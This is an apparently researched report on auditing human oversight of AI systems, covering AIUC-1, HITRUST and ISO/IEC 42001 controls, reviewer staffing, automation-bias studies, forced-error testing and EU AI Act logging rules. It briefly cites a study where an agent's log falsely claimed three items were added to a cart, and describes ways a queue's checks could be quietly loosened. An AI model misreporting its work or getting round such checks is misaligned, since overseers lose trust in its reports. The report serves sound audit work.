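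AIUC is stricter about automatic limits than about human review. According to the software vendor Aguardic, all four requirements in its reliability domain are mandatory, and one of them restricts unsafe tool calls, the actions an agent takes through other software. Under the April terms, a certified bank must therefore stop its agent from making forbidden transfers, but does not need a person to review doubtful advice.

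Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy judgement-based requirements in the safety domain, and advises buyers to review the specific testing behind them. For C007, the warning applies most clearly to the definition and the workflow, since detection calls for evidence from the software. AIUC-1 also requires third-party testing at least every three months, but this covers harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's intended scope and risks the company has defined itself. It does not examine the people who review the agent's work. A buyer could therefore have test results from last month but evidence about the review queue that is nearly a year old.

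### Stopping the agent

C009 requires mechanisms for real-time user feedback and for human intervention, so that people can deal promptly with harmful or wrong outputs (LatticeFlow AI). Open Cybersecurity describes these mechanisms as controls that let the end user pause, stop or redirect the agent. Neither summary indicates whether C009 is mandatory, which of its controls are core or what evidence an auditor would normally expect, so an auditor needs AIUC's full text for these details.

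The two descriptions differ on who intervenes. "Human intervention" could mean action by the company's own staff, while a button for the end user lets that user intervene. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the end user is the recruiter, who can also be the trained overseer the AI Act describes. For the bank's agent, the end user is a customer with no training and no view of how the agent treats anyone else. She can stop it from cancelling the wrong standing order if she notices in time, but she has no reason to press the button if it misleads her about a savings product.

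The end user may also have no interest in preventing the harm. A landlord who uses an agent to screen tenants can stop it at any moment, but a rejected applicant cannot. C009 may then protect the user and leave the person most affected without a remedy. A company that relies on end users to intervene should therefore identify who else its agent can harm and give an employee the power to act for them.

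Open Cybersecurity adds that the controls should be accessible and refers to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, international recommendations for making web content accessible to people with disabilities. In practice, a blind customer should be able to find the stop button with a screen reader, and a customer who cannot use a mouse should be able to press it from the keyboard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* have auditors check whether user-facing systems went through accessibility and usability testing. Records from these tests could also show whether customers can reach the stop button.

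Feedback covers a wider range of signals. *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes rating buttons and surveys. It also includes implicit feedback, which the company infers from behaviour, such as whether a user accepts a suggestion or immediately rephrases her question. FINOS considers that implicit feedback can be a less biased indicator of success. But it has a serious weakness for oversight, because a clerk who accepts every suggestion unread produces the same signal as one who accepts them after checking.

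HITRUST concentrates on the operator's ability to intervene. Its draft requirement has two elements: human operators can evaluate the model's outputs, and they can intervene in actions that the model initiates. The assessor examines each element at three levels:

- For policy, the assessor establishes whether the organisation has a policy on the element. The policy may be written or undocumented, within the terms of the scoring rubric.
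- For procedure, the assessor determines whether the organisation's procedures explain how staff actually do it. These may be undocumented too.
- For implementation, the assessor looks for evidence that the element is in place, using a sample where possible. One suggested test is to review the application and confirm that an operator can evaluate outputs and intervene.

This approach fills part of the gap in C007, because an assessor who follows it has to check what a person can do in the software. It also applies to outputs in general, so a weak definition of "high-risk" cannot exclude an output. But the suggested test only shows that operators can intervene. The bank would pass if an operator could open any reply and cancel any transfer, even if no operator had done either all year. To find out whether operators do intervene, the assessor would have to go beyond the example and sample actual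 interventions.

### Who the reviewers are

AIUC-1 has little on the competence of reviewers, which matters as much as working intervention controls. None of the 49 items in LatticeFlow AI's paraphrase mentions the training or competence of the people who review outputs. The closest is E004, which requires a named lead for system changes that need formal approval. That person is accountable for the change but does not have to review any outputs.

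ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger here. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, make sure they have it, and keep documented evidence. The bank would have to decide, for example, whether a reviewer of savings advice needs a financial qualification. An auditor can then compare that decision with the staff records.

The standard's guidance on responsible use suggests that organisations decide at which stages of a system's life they need meaningful human oversight. It also mentions human reviewers who check outputs and have authority to override the system's decisions. This is guidance, so the bank may choose another way to meet its objectives. Two controls in the standard's Annex A, A.3.3 and A.8.3, deal with reports of problems, and FINOS connects both with channels through which users can report harm or ethical concerns.

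An organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. An auditor or buyer should read that statement early, since the certificate alone does not show which controls the organisation chose. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alongside AIUC-1. The advice is sound for oversight, but the bank may have competent reviewers under one certificate and a working detector under the other, and still have too few reviewers to handle what the detector finds.

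The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix comes with separate audit steps for companies that supply AI applications and for their customers, a division similar to the AI Act's split between provider and deployer. For customers, the Alliance calls for an independent assessment at least once a year that covers outside services as well as internal practices. The people who manage the AI systems must not influence or control the assessment. At the bank, the head of customer service could not decide whether her own review queue was adequate. The supplier's auditor checks whether the scope of the audit explicitly includes AI functions (Cloud Security Alliance). This is useful because a general audit of the bank's software might not cover the agent.

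The following table compares the demands that bear on oversight.

| Scheme | Criteria | People | Tools | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 C007, April 2026 copy (myctrl.tools) | Written definition of high-risk output (core) | Assigned reviewers and escalation (supplemental) | Automated detection (core) | Response times and review decisions (supplemental) |
| AIUC-1 C009, from summaries (LatticeFlow AI, Open Cybersecurity) | Harmful or wrong outputs | End users, possibly staff | Feedback channel; pause, stop and redirect controls | Not specified |
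| HITRUST, draft | Outputs and model-initiated actions in general | Human operators | Means to evaluate and intervene | Policy and procedures, possibly undocumented |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's own objectives for responsible use | Competent staff; reviewers who can override (guidance) | Channels for reporting concerns | Evidence of competence; statement of applicability |
| AI Controls Matrix, independent assessment (Cloud Security Alliance) | Applicable standards and regulations | Assessors independent of those who manage the AI | Not specified | Evidence that the assessment covers AI operations |

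### A queue with too few reviewers

None of these demands sets a number of reviewers. The right number depends on the system, but an auditor can work it out from four figures. Suppose the bank's agent sends 40,000 replies a day, the detector flags 0.5% of them and a proper review takes five minutes. The daily workload is

40,000 × 0.005 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes,

which is 200 reviews and almost 17 hours of work. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift has 480 minutes. She can complete 96 reviews if she never takes a break, so 104 flagged replies are still waiting when she goes home. The next day brings another 200.

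The table shows how the queue grows if the agent and the reviewers work the same days and the reviewers always take the oldest case first.

| Working days since the start | Waiting, one reviewer | Time to reach the newest case | Waiting, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 1.1 working days | 8 |
| 5 | 520 | 5.4 working days | 40 |
| 20 | 2,080 | 21.7 working days | 160 |

After four weeks, if the agent gives a customer dangerous advice, nobody at the bank will read it for more than another four weeks. If the agent also runs at weekends but the reviewer doesn't work then, the queue grows by 920 a week instead of 520. Two reviewers almost keep up, but the queue still never clears. Three can complete 288 reviews a day, which leaves some time for breaks and difficult cases. They would fall behind if the detector flagged more than 0.72% of replies, as it might after a change to the model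 or a rush of unusual questions.

A bank with enough reviewers can still miss a short deadline if they work the wrong hours. Suppose the agent's replies arrive evenly around the clock, all the reviewers work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., and the bank promises to review every flagged reply within four hours. A reply flagged between 5 p.m. and 5 a.m. will wait more than four hours before anyone arrives. That period covers half the day, so about 100 of the 200 flagged replies will miss the deadline, even if the bank hires fifty reviewers for the day shift.

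The core evidence for C007 would not show any of this. The written definition could be excellent and the detector could work perfectly, since the detector fills the queue. A runbook might name the reviewer and set a four-hour target without showing whether she meets it. The most useful document is an export from the ticketing system that shows when each reply was flagged, when the reviewer made a decision, and how long each open case has been waiting. The April copy places this kind of tracking under the supplemental control, so a company that submits only the core evidence does not have to produce it.

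Even that export can look normal when staffing is inadequate, because a manager can empty the queue in other ways. If the reviewer spends 2.4 minutes on each reply instead of five, she finishes all 200 in a day, but the times between her decisions show that each review takes less than half the time it should. If the manager raises the detector's threshold until it flags 0.24% of replies, the reviewer receives 96 a day and can give each one five minutes, but 104 replies a day that met the old threshold go out unreviewed. The change appears in the configuration file's history and in the sudden fall in flags. The ticketing system might also close old cases automatically, which an auditor can detect by looking for cases with a closing time but no reviewer's decision.

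An auditor should therefore compare the number of flags, taken directly from the detector, with the number of decisions reviewers recorded. If the bank's detector raised 200 flags on an ordinary day and reviewers recorded 96 decisions, the auditor would have reason to question staffing, regardless of the commitments in the runbook.

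## Whether human overseers catch errors, and how to test it

A bank can have enough reviewers to clear its review queue every day and still let its AI agent's dangerous advice through, because a reviewer may read a bad reply and approve it. Oversight requirements depend on reviewers noticing errors in an AI system's outputs. Researchers have tested whether people do this in studies of pilots, doctors, recruiters and programmers, with mixed results. An auditor can run a similar test on a particular system's reviewers.

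### The argument behind oversight requirements

The case for human oversight rests on four premises:

1. The overseer sees the problem.
2. She understands it well enough to know what to do.
3. She is free to act and willing to do so.
4. She acts before the harm occurs.

If any premise fails, oversight does not prevent the harm, however well the others hold. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what this demands of the person. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

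- Causal power means that she can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and what each intervention would do.
- Self-control means that she can choose any available course of action and follow it through. A person whose job is so dull that her mind wanders does not have it.
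- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

The first two premises require epistemic access, and the third requires the other three conditions. Time affects several of these conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that a reviewer with only seconds to react may not learn enough to decide, and that an override available for a split second gives her little real power.

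Auditors can easily overlook an overseer's intentions. A recruiter who has to find the best candidates and also correct an unfair ranking tool has two jobs that may conflict. If she must also file a report after every override, she may leave a bad ranking alone when she doubts she can justify changing it, even though those reports would look like good evidence of oversight in an audit file.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a matter of degree and do not specify how much a given setting needs. An auditor can therefore use their conditions to decide what to examine, but not to determine whether the oversight is effective enough to pass.

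### What three good success rates add up to

A simple calculation shows how losses accumulate. Suppose the bank's detector flags 90% of harmful replies, reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged ones as harmful, and they intervene in time in 95% of those cases. The share of harmful replies that the bank stops is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about 68%.

Out of 1,000 harmful replies, the detector misses 100, reviewers approve 180 by mistake, and another 36 reach the customer before anyone can stop them. Almost a third get through, although each rate looks acceptable on its own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly makes the effectiveness of oversight depend on how detectable errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work.

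The bank can multiply the rates only if it measures each one on the replies that passed the previous stage. If it measures recognition on obvious examples from a training course, the result will be too high.

By the same calculation, perfect recognition would stop 171 more harmful replies, compared with 76 for a perfect detector and 36 for perfect timing. Recognition is also the hardest rate to measure from ordinary records. Timestamps show a late intervention, but a reviewer who misses a harmful reply leaves the same record as one who correctly approves a harmless reply.

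### Trusting the system too much or too little

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a bank reviewer assumes that unflagged replies are safe. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the reviewer approves a reply because the system gave it a low risk score.

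Sterz and colleagues point out that this behaviour can be rational, because when a system is usually right, it makes sense for reviewers to focus their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may also slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". People can therefore oversee a good system less well than a mediocre one.

The effect appears among trained professionals. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when they had the information they needed to catch the problem. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, but that figure does not show how often they were wrong.

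Explanations do not reliably help overseers catch AI errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A provider that meets Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act by supplying interpretation tools may still have overseers who accept wrong outputs.

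People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found signs of this in an experiment published in 2024. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one job or loan applicant from each of 12 pairs.

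The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The JRC paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to choose well. It divided them into three groups of similar size:

- One group chose without AI.
- Another received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality.
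- The last received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the applicant the AI rated better only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even when its grades for the two were clearly different. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, although following either would have earned most of them more money.

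Yet the generic model influenced the professionals' decisions. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but neither explanation fits easily, because people rejected almost half of the recommendations and their decisions still reflected some of the model's bias.

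The researchers had told the professionals about the risk of discrimination, so lack of information does not explain this well. Their intentions may explain more. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A real recruiter sees more than six facts about an applicant and has more at stake than a few euros, so the exact percentages may not apply in a workplace. The experiment still gives an auditor good reason to doubt that a warning in the training material will prevent discrimination.

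### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An agent's work is harder to review than a single recommendation because it involves many steps. Even so, 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems studied by Pan and colleagues relied mainly on human evaluation (cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes caused an automatic check to fail, while others were silent defects that passed the checks. Participants readily found the mistakes that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the silent defects and were highly confident when they did. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

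The researchers also recorded gaze, heart signals, clicks and cursor movements. They warn against treating activity as proof of oversight, because a person can keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content. An auditor should be equally careful with a log that shows a reviewer scrolling through every page.

Showing the reviewer more of the agent's work may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology firm used it for three set tasks and could correct it as it worked. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes. One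 participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. These participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The small sample makes these estimates imprecise, but they suggest that a provider cannot prove better oversight by showing that reviews are faster or reviewers more confident.

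*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the agents while they run. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a full list of an agent's steps overwhelms people, while a summary can hide the step that went wrong.

*EduPanel* (2026) directly measured how often experts catch errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised a problem in the system's.

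If the bank's reviewers recognised only 44% of harmful replies, the bank would stop about 38% of them instead of 68%. Teaching videos differ greatly from financial advice, so this only illustrates how much the result depends on the reviewers' recognition rate, which few companies measure.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

For Green, these weaknesses are a reason to reconsider oversight policies altogether. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. His argument runs as follows:

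1. Officials want to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate, unfair or inflexible to decide alone.
2. A policy allows them to use it if a person oversees its decisions.
3. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
4. The algorithm's faults therefore remain, while the policy makes its use appear safe.

On this view, weak oversight can be worse than none, because without it the officials might have had to improve or abandon the algorithm. Weak oversight also shifts blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the person overseeing it.

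Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and that judicial discretion does not make it good enough for that purpose.

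Green's argument depends mostly on the third step, but the evidence for that step is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

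Human oversight improves on an AI's output only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. A doctor may do better with AI than without it and still do no better than the AI alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But an average can hide the value of a doctor who adds nothing in ordinary cases yet catches a rare, fatal mistake.

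Better design can also strengthen oversight. In one method, the person makes a preliminary decision before seeing the system's suggestion. Green accepts that this can improve results, but Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less. In another, the system produces a short list of answers that very probably contains the right one. If the list has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses. Sterz and colleagues cite work showing that people are more accurate at certain tasks when they choose from such a list.

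A company can also choose a system that is easier to oversee. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At a bank with 1,000 cases a day, the difference would be 96 reviews a day, enough to occupy one full-time reviewer at five minutes per review.

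Green doubts that design and training will be enough. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff who then have to check it. He also argues that perfect oversight would not justify a system with an unjust purpose, such as one that expands surveillance. That point is sound, but an audit of a system's oversight cannot settle whether anyone should use the system at all.

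The AI Act addresses part of Green's objection. It requires accuracy, good data and risk management as well as oversight, so a provider cannot lawfully offer a human reviewer as a substitute for a working system. But the Act does not expressly require anyone to show by experiment that overseers catch errors. Green's proposal would add that requirement.

He calls his two-stage proposal institutional oversight. First, an agency must justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Without that evidence, the proposal assumes that the oversight does not work. Developers would test the oversight in the laboratory, preferably with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm. Second, the public or an elected body must review and approve the agency's report before the agency can use the algorithm. The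 agency would then keep monitoring its staff's decisions.

The second stage would be hard to transfer to a private bank, which has no city council to approve its customer-service agent. The first stage suits an audit well. An auditor can ask for test results from before the launch and treat their absence as a weakness in the control's design. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the AI Act itself to require tests of human oversight. It reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

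### Testing overseers with deliberate errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers outputs that contain known errors and count how many they catch. The Spanish agency AESIA recommends this method, which it calls "forced error", as a measure against automation bias. The provider builds a mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer uses this mode before release and in training, then analyses how staff respond.

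In the agency's benefits example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. Asking for the correct answer is useful because officials then cannot pass by rejecting every proposal.

AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, since a planted error in a live system could cause a real one. This is sensible for insulin doses and benefit payments, but people who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than usual. A deployer can reduce this effect by using realistic cases, keeping the normal workload and not announcing which sessions contain errors. The catch rate will probably still be somewhat higher than in live use.

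The choice of errors can change the result even more. The experts in *EduPanel* caught nearly twice as many of the largest errors as of the smallest, so a company could improve its score by planting obvious mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the test should include silent errors that no automatic check reveals. An auditor should compare the planted errors with the harms in the company's risk assessment, and preferably choose some of the errors to plant. The errors should be fairly rare, because reviewers who find one in every third case will start to expect them. The test must also score reviewers' decisions on correct outputs, to show how often they reject good work.

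The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on "testing for automation bias", next to one on awareness of it (DIN). The table of contents places both clauses and the start of the next on the same page, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure. The heading does not specify who must run the test or what result would be good enough. A mandatory test would still go further than the awareness required by Article 14(4)(b).

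Missing a planted error does not by itself show automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without AI. To find out, the deployer needs to compare reviewers' error rates with and without the system's proposals. If officials misjudge 10 of 100 benefit cases on their own, but 30 of 100 similar cases when the system proposes a wrong amount, the proposals account for about 20 of the errors. The remedies also differ. Officials who get cases wrong on their own need training in the benefit rules, while those misled by the system might do better if they assessed each case before seeing its proposal.

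### What 27 catches out of 30 can prove

Suppose the bank plants 30 errors and its reviewers catch 27, or 90%. With so small a sample, that result could partly reflect luck. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 73% to 98%. Reviewers with a true rate of 73% would catch 27 or more in only about one in 40 such tests, and reviewers with a true rate of 98% would catch 27 or fewer about as rarely.

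The table shows how the interval changes with the number of planted errors.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

If the bank has promised that reviewers will recognise at least 80% of harmful replies, a result of 27 out of 30 is consistent with the promise but isn't enough to demonstrate it, while 90 out of 100 is. Using 27 out of 30 in the earlier calculation, with the same rates for detection and timing, the bank could be stopping anywhere from about 62% to 84% of harmful replies.

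The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. It does not correct for planted errors that are too easy or for reviewers who know about the test. It also assumes that all reviewers are equally likely to catch an error. If five reviewers each received six of the errors and one of them made all three misses, the overall catch rate would be 90%, even though that reviewer caught only half of hers.

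Someone also has to decide what share of errors reviewers must catch. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) identifies this as a basic difficulty with the Act's demand for effective oversight, because there is no objective measure of "safe enough". The company can at least derive a pass mark from its risk assessment before the test and explain it to the auditor. A pass mark chosen afterwards proves very little. The company should repeat the test after reviewers have used the system for some months, because they can become more careless with experience.

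### Why override rates mislead

An easier measure, which most companies already have, is how often reviewers override the system. Some official guidance treats a low rate as a warning sign. Green cites documents from European data-protection authorities and the UK Information Commissioner's Office under which decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. The suspicion is reasonable, because a clerk who approves everything unread has an override rate of zero, but so would a careful clerk whose system made no errors.

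The table below gives four invented cases of 1,000 outputs each. It assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a correct one creates an error. The last row uses the rates from *EduPanel*, where experts caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs.

| System and reviewers | Wrong outputs before review | Overrides | Justified overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
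| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| Poor system, careful reviewers | 120 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Accurate system, reviewers who object too readily | 10 | 103 | 4 | 105 |

The first two cases both have an override rate of 1%, but the review works perfectly in one and hardly at all in the other. The last two both have rates of about 10%, but reviewers remove most of the errors in one and increase them from 10 to 105 in the other. The increase happens because correct outputs far outnumber errors, so wrongly rejecting even a modest share of them adds more errors than the reviewers catch.

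Real overrides can also do harm. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention. Many judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. In the JRC experiment, professionals departed from the AI's recommendations in almost half of their choices, but the discriminatory model still affected the outcome.

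Override rates still help an auditor decide where to look. A sudden fall after a software update may mean that the system has improved, that the override button has moved or that reviewers have stopped reading. Different rates for men and women, or for day and night shifts, also need explaining. To find the cause, the auditor should take separate samples of overrides and approvals, and have a qualified person decide each case again without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. The sample of approvals will usually have to be larger, because missed errors may be rare and the record doesn't identify them.

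## What an audit trail is and which events it must record

An auditor can sample a reviewer's overrides and approvals only if the system recorded them. Suppose a lender uses software that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default and recommends refusal above a set limit, but a loan officer makes the decision. A refused applicant complains the following year, when nobody remembers the application. The lender must work out from its records what the software recommended, which data the software used and what the officer did.

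### Events, logs and audit trails

Under prEN 18229-1, the draft European logging standard, an event can be any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. For example, an event occurs when the software scores an application or when an officer fails to answer an alert within an hour, though the software needs a timer to detect the missed response.

A log is an automatically generated record of events in a system, often with one entry for each event. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 uses the word more broadly, to include entries that people write manually, for example to explain an override. Manual entries can add to the log that the AI Act requires but cannot replace it, because the Act requires automatic recording. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* makes the same point about manual documentation.

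An audit trail has to let an outsider work out what happened and who was responsible, so its records must be linked. A log of loan scores, however large, is not an audit trail unless each score is linked to an application and to the loan officer's decision. The link can be as simple as a case number that appears in the software's log, the loan file and the archive of letters.

The European draft uses "traceability" more narrowly. In its note on Article 12 of the Act, traceability means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs can meet this definition without recording who refused the applicant.

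Companies sometimes offer auditors other material in place of an audit trail:

- Technical documentation describes how the provider built the system and how it should work. It is the same for every applicant. Under the ISO/IEC draft it also has to justify the choice of events to log and specify what happens when the log's memory is full, so an auditor can compare the log with it.
- Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system to detect events that need attention. An officer who watches a dashboard all day may monitor the system well and leave no record of it.
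- An explanation gives the reasons for an output, for example that two missed payments raised the applicant's score. A log entry that records a default risk of 27% does not explain why the model arrived at 27%.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so this will cover the lender's software. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes, which European Commission's *Article 12* sets out:

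- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The lender might, for instance, start using a model for small consumer loans to screen mortgages.
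- Helping the provider monitor the system after sale, for example by comparing scores with later repayments.
- Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation. The lender might notice that refusals doubled after an update.

None of these purposes is to let an applicant contest a decision. A log that has good information about the system's behaviour but little about any one applicant could arguably satisfy Article 12.

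Help Net Security observes that the Act prescribes no log format or list of fields, except for remote biometric identification. Article 12 covers the system's ability to log events and does not expressly require the lender to keep logging switched on. But the lender must follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to cover how deployers collect and interpret the logs. A careful provider will also tell deployers to leave logging on, and an auditor should look for that instruction.

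### The minimum record for biometric identification

For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) does list what the system must be able to record:

- the start and end of each use, with dates and times
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

If a stadium's system matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, the log would contain the visitor's image, the list, and the names of the two people who confirmed the identification. The recorded period of use may be less informative, because the European draft defines "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. One entry could therefore cover an entire football game.

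The list requires input data only for matches. If the cameras fail to recognise a banned fan, the system need not keep his image. This spares thousands of ordinary visitors from having their faces stored, but an auditor cannot work out from the log how many banned fans the system missed. To measure that, the stadium would have to put volunteers' photographs on a test list, send the volunteers past the cameras and count the alerts.

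### Six months, and who has to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial firms keep these logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law.

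The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short for loan decisions. If a lender refuses an application on 14 March, the minimum period ends in mid-September. An applicant who learns in November that the software used a stranger's credit file may find that the lender has deleted the log entry. The lender would then have to explain why six months was appropriate for a system whose mistakes can take longer to discover.

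An auditor also needs to check who controls the logs. If the lender runs the software on its own servers, it probably controls them. If the provider hosts the software, the provider may have the only copy, and each company may assume that the other is keeping the logs. The auditor can find out who has them by asking both companies for the entries on one application from five months ago, which is still within the minimum retention period.

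### How the European draft selects events

prEN 18229-1 has providers choose which events to log from an analysis of what could go wrong. A provider identifies hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and the situations that would expose people to them. It then sets a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and the features of those situations.

The free sample of the draft contains the definitions and general principles, and ends partway through the first row of a table of traceability levels. Under that row, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until it is possible to identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take far longer than six months. The remaining rows and the detailed requirements are available only in the paid version, though their headings are free to read.

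Those headings, in the table of contents from DIN, divide the events into five groups:

- events that help analyse hazardous situations in which the system may be "presenting a risk", the legal term from Article 12
- other events that help analyse hazardous situations
- events that may indicate a substantial modification
- events for monitoring after sale
- events that help the deployer monitor operation

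A separate clause deals with biometric identification. The groups follow the purposes in Article 12 closely, but the headings do not specify individual events.

appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes a similar process in five steps. The provider of the loan software might apply them as follows:

1. It defines the purpose, conditions of use and planned changes. The software screens consumer loans of up to €20,000, and the provider updates it every quarter.
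2. It identifies situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. The software might refuse too many older applicants, or the lender might use it for mortgages.
3. It sets conditions that would reveal each situation. One might be a refusal rate for applicants over 60 that is five percentage points above the rate in testing. Another might be any loan above €20,000.
4. It decides what to log for each risk. These conditions call for the applicant's age group, the recommendation and the size of the loan.
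5. It builds the logging function and reports on it.

An auditor can follow this chain in both directions. If the provider identified the mortgage risk but the software doesn't record loan amounts, the log has a design flaw. If the software should record them but the field is empty for all of June, the control failed in operation.

With this method, gaps in the risk analysis can become gaps in the log. For example, a provider that never considers age discrimination will probably not record age groups. CEN's draft standard on AI risk management (2026) includes headings on foreseeable misuse and risk scenarios, which should catch some omissions. According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running. prEN 18229-1 accordingly has a heading for "continual reassessment of events to log", but a provider that adds a field later cannot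 recover the data it failed to record earlier.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and its information model

Parts of three other documents count as requirements of the European draft: EN 18286 on quality management, the draft on risk management and ISO/IEC 24970. Only EN 18286 is already a harmonised standard. According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation, while the European draft links it to the Act and contains the mapping needed for a presumption of conformity.

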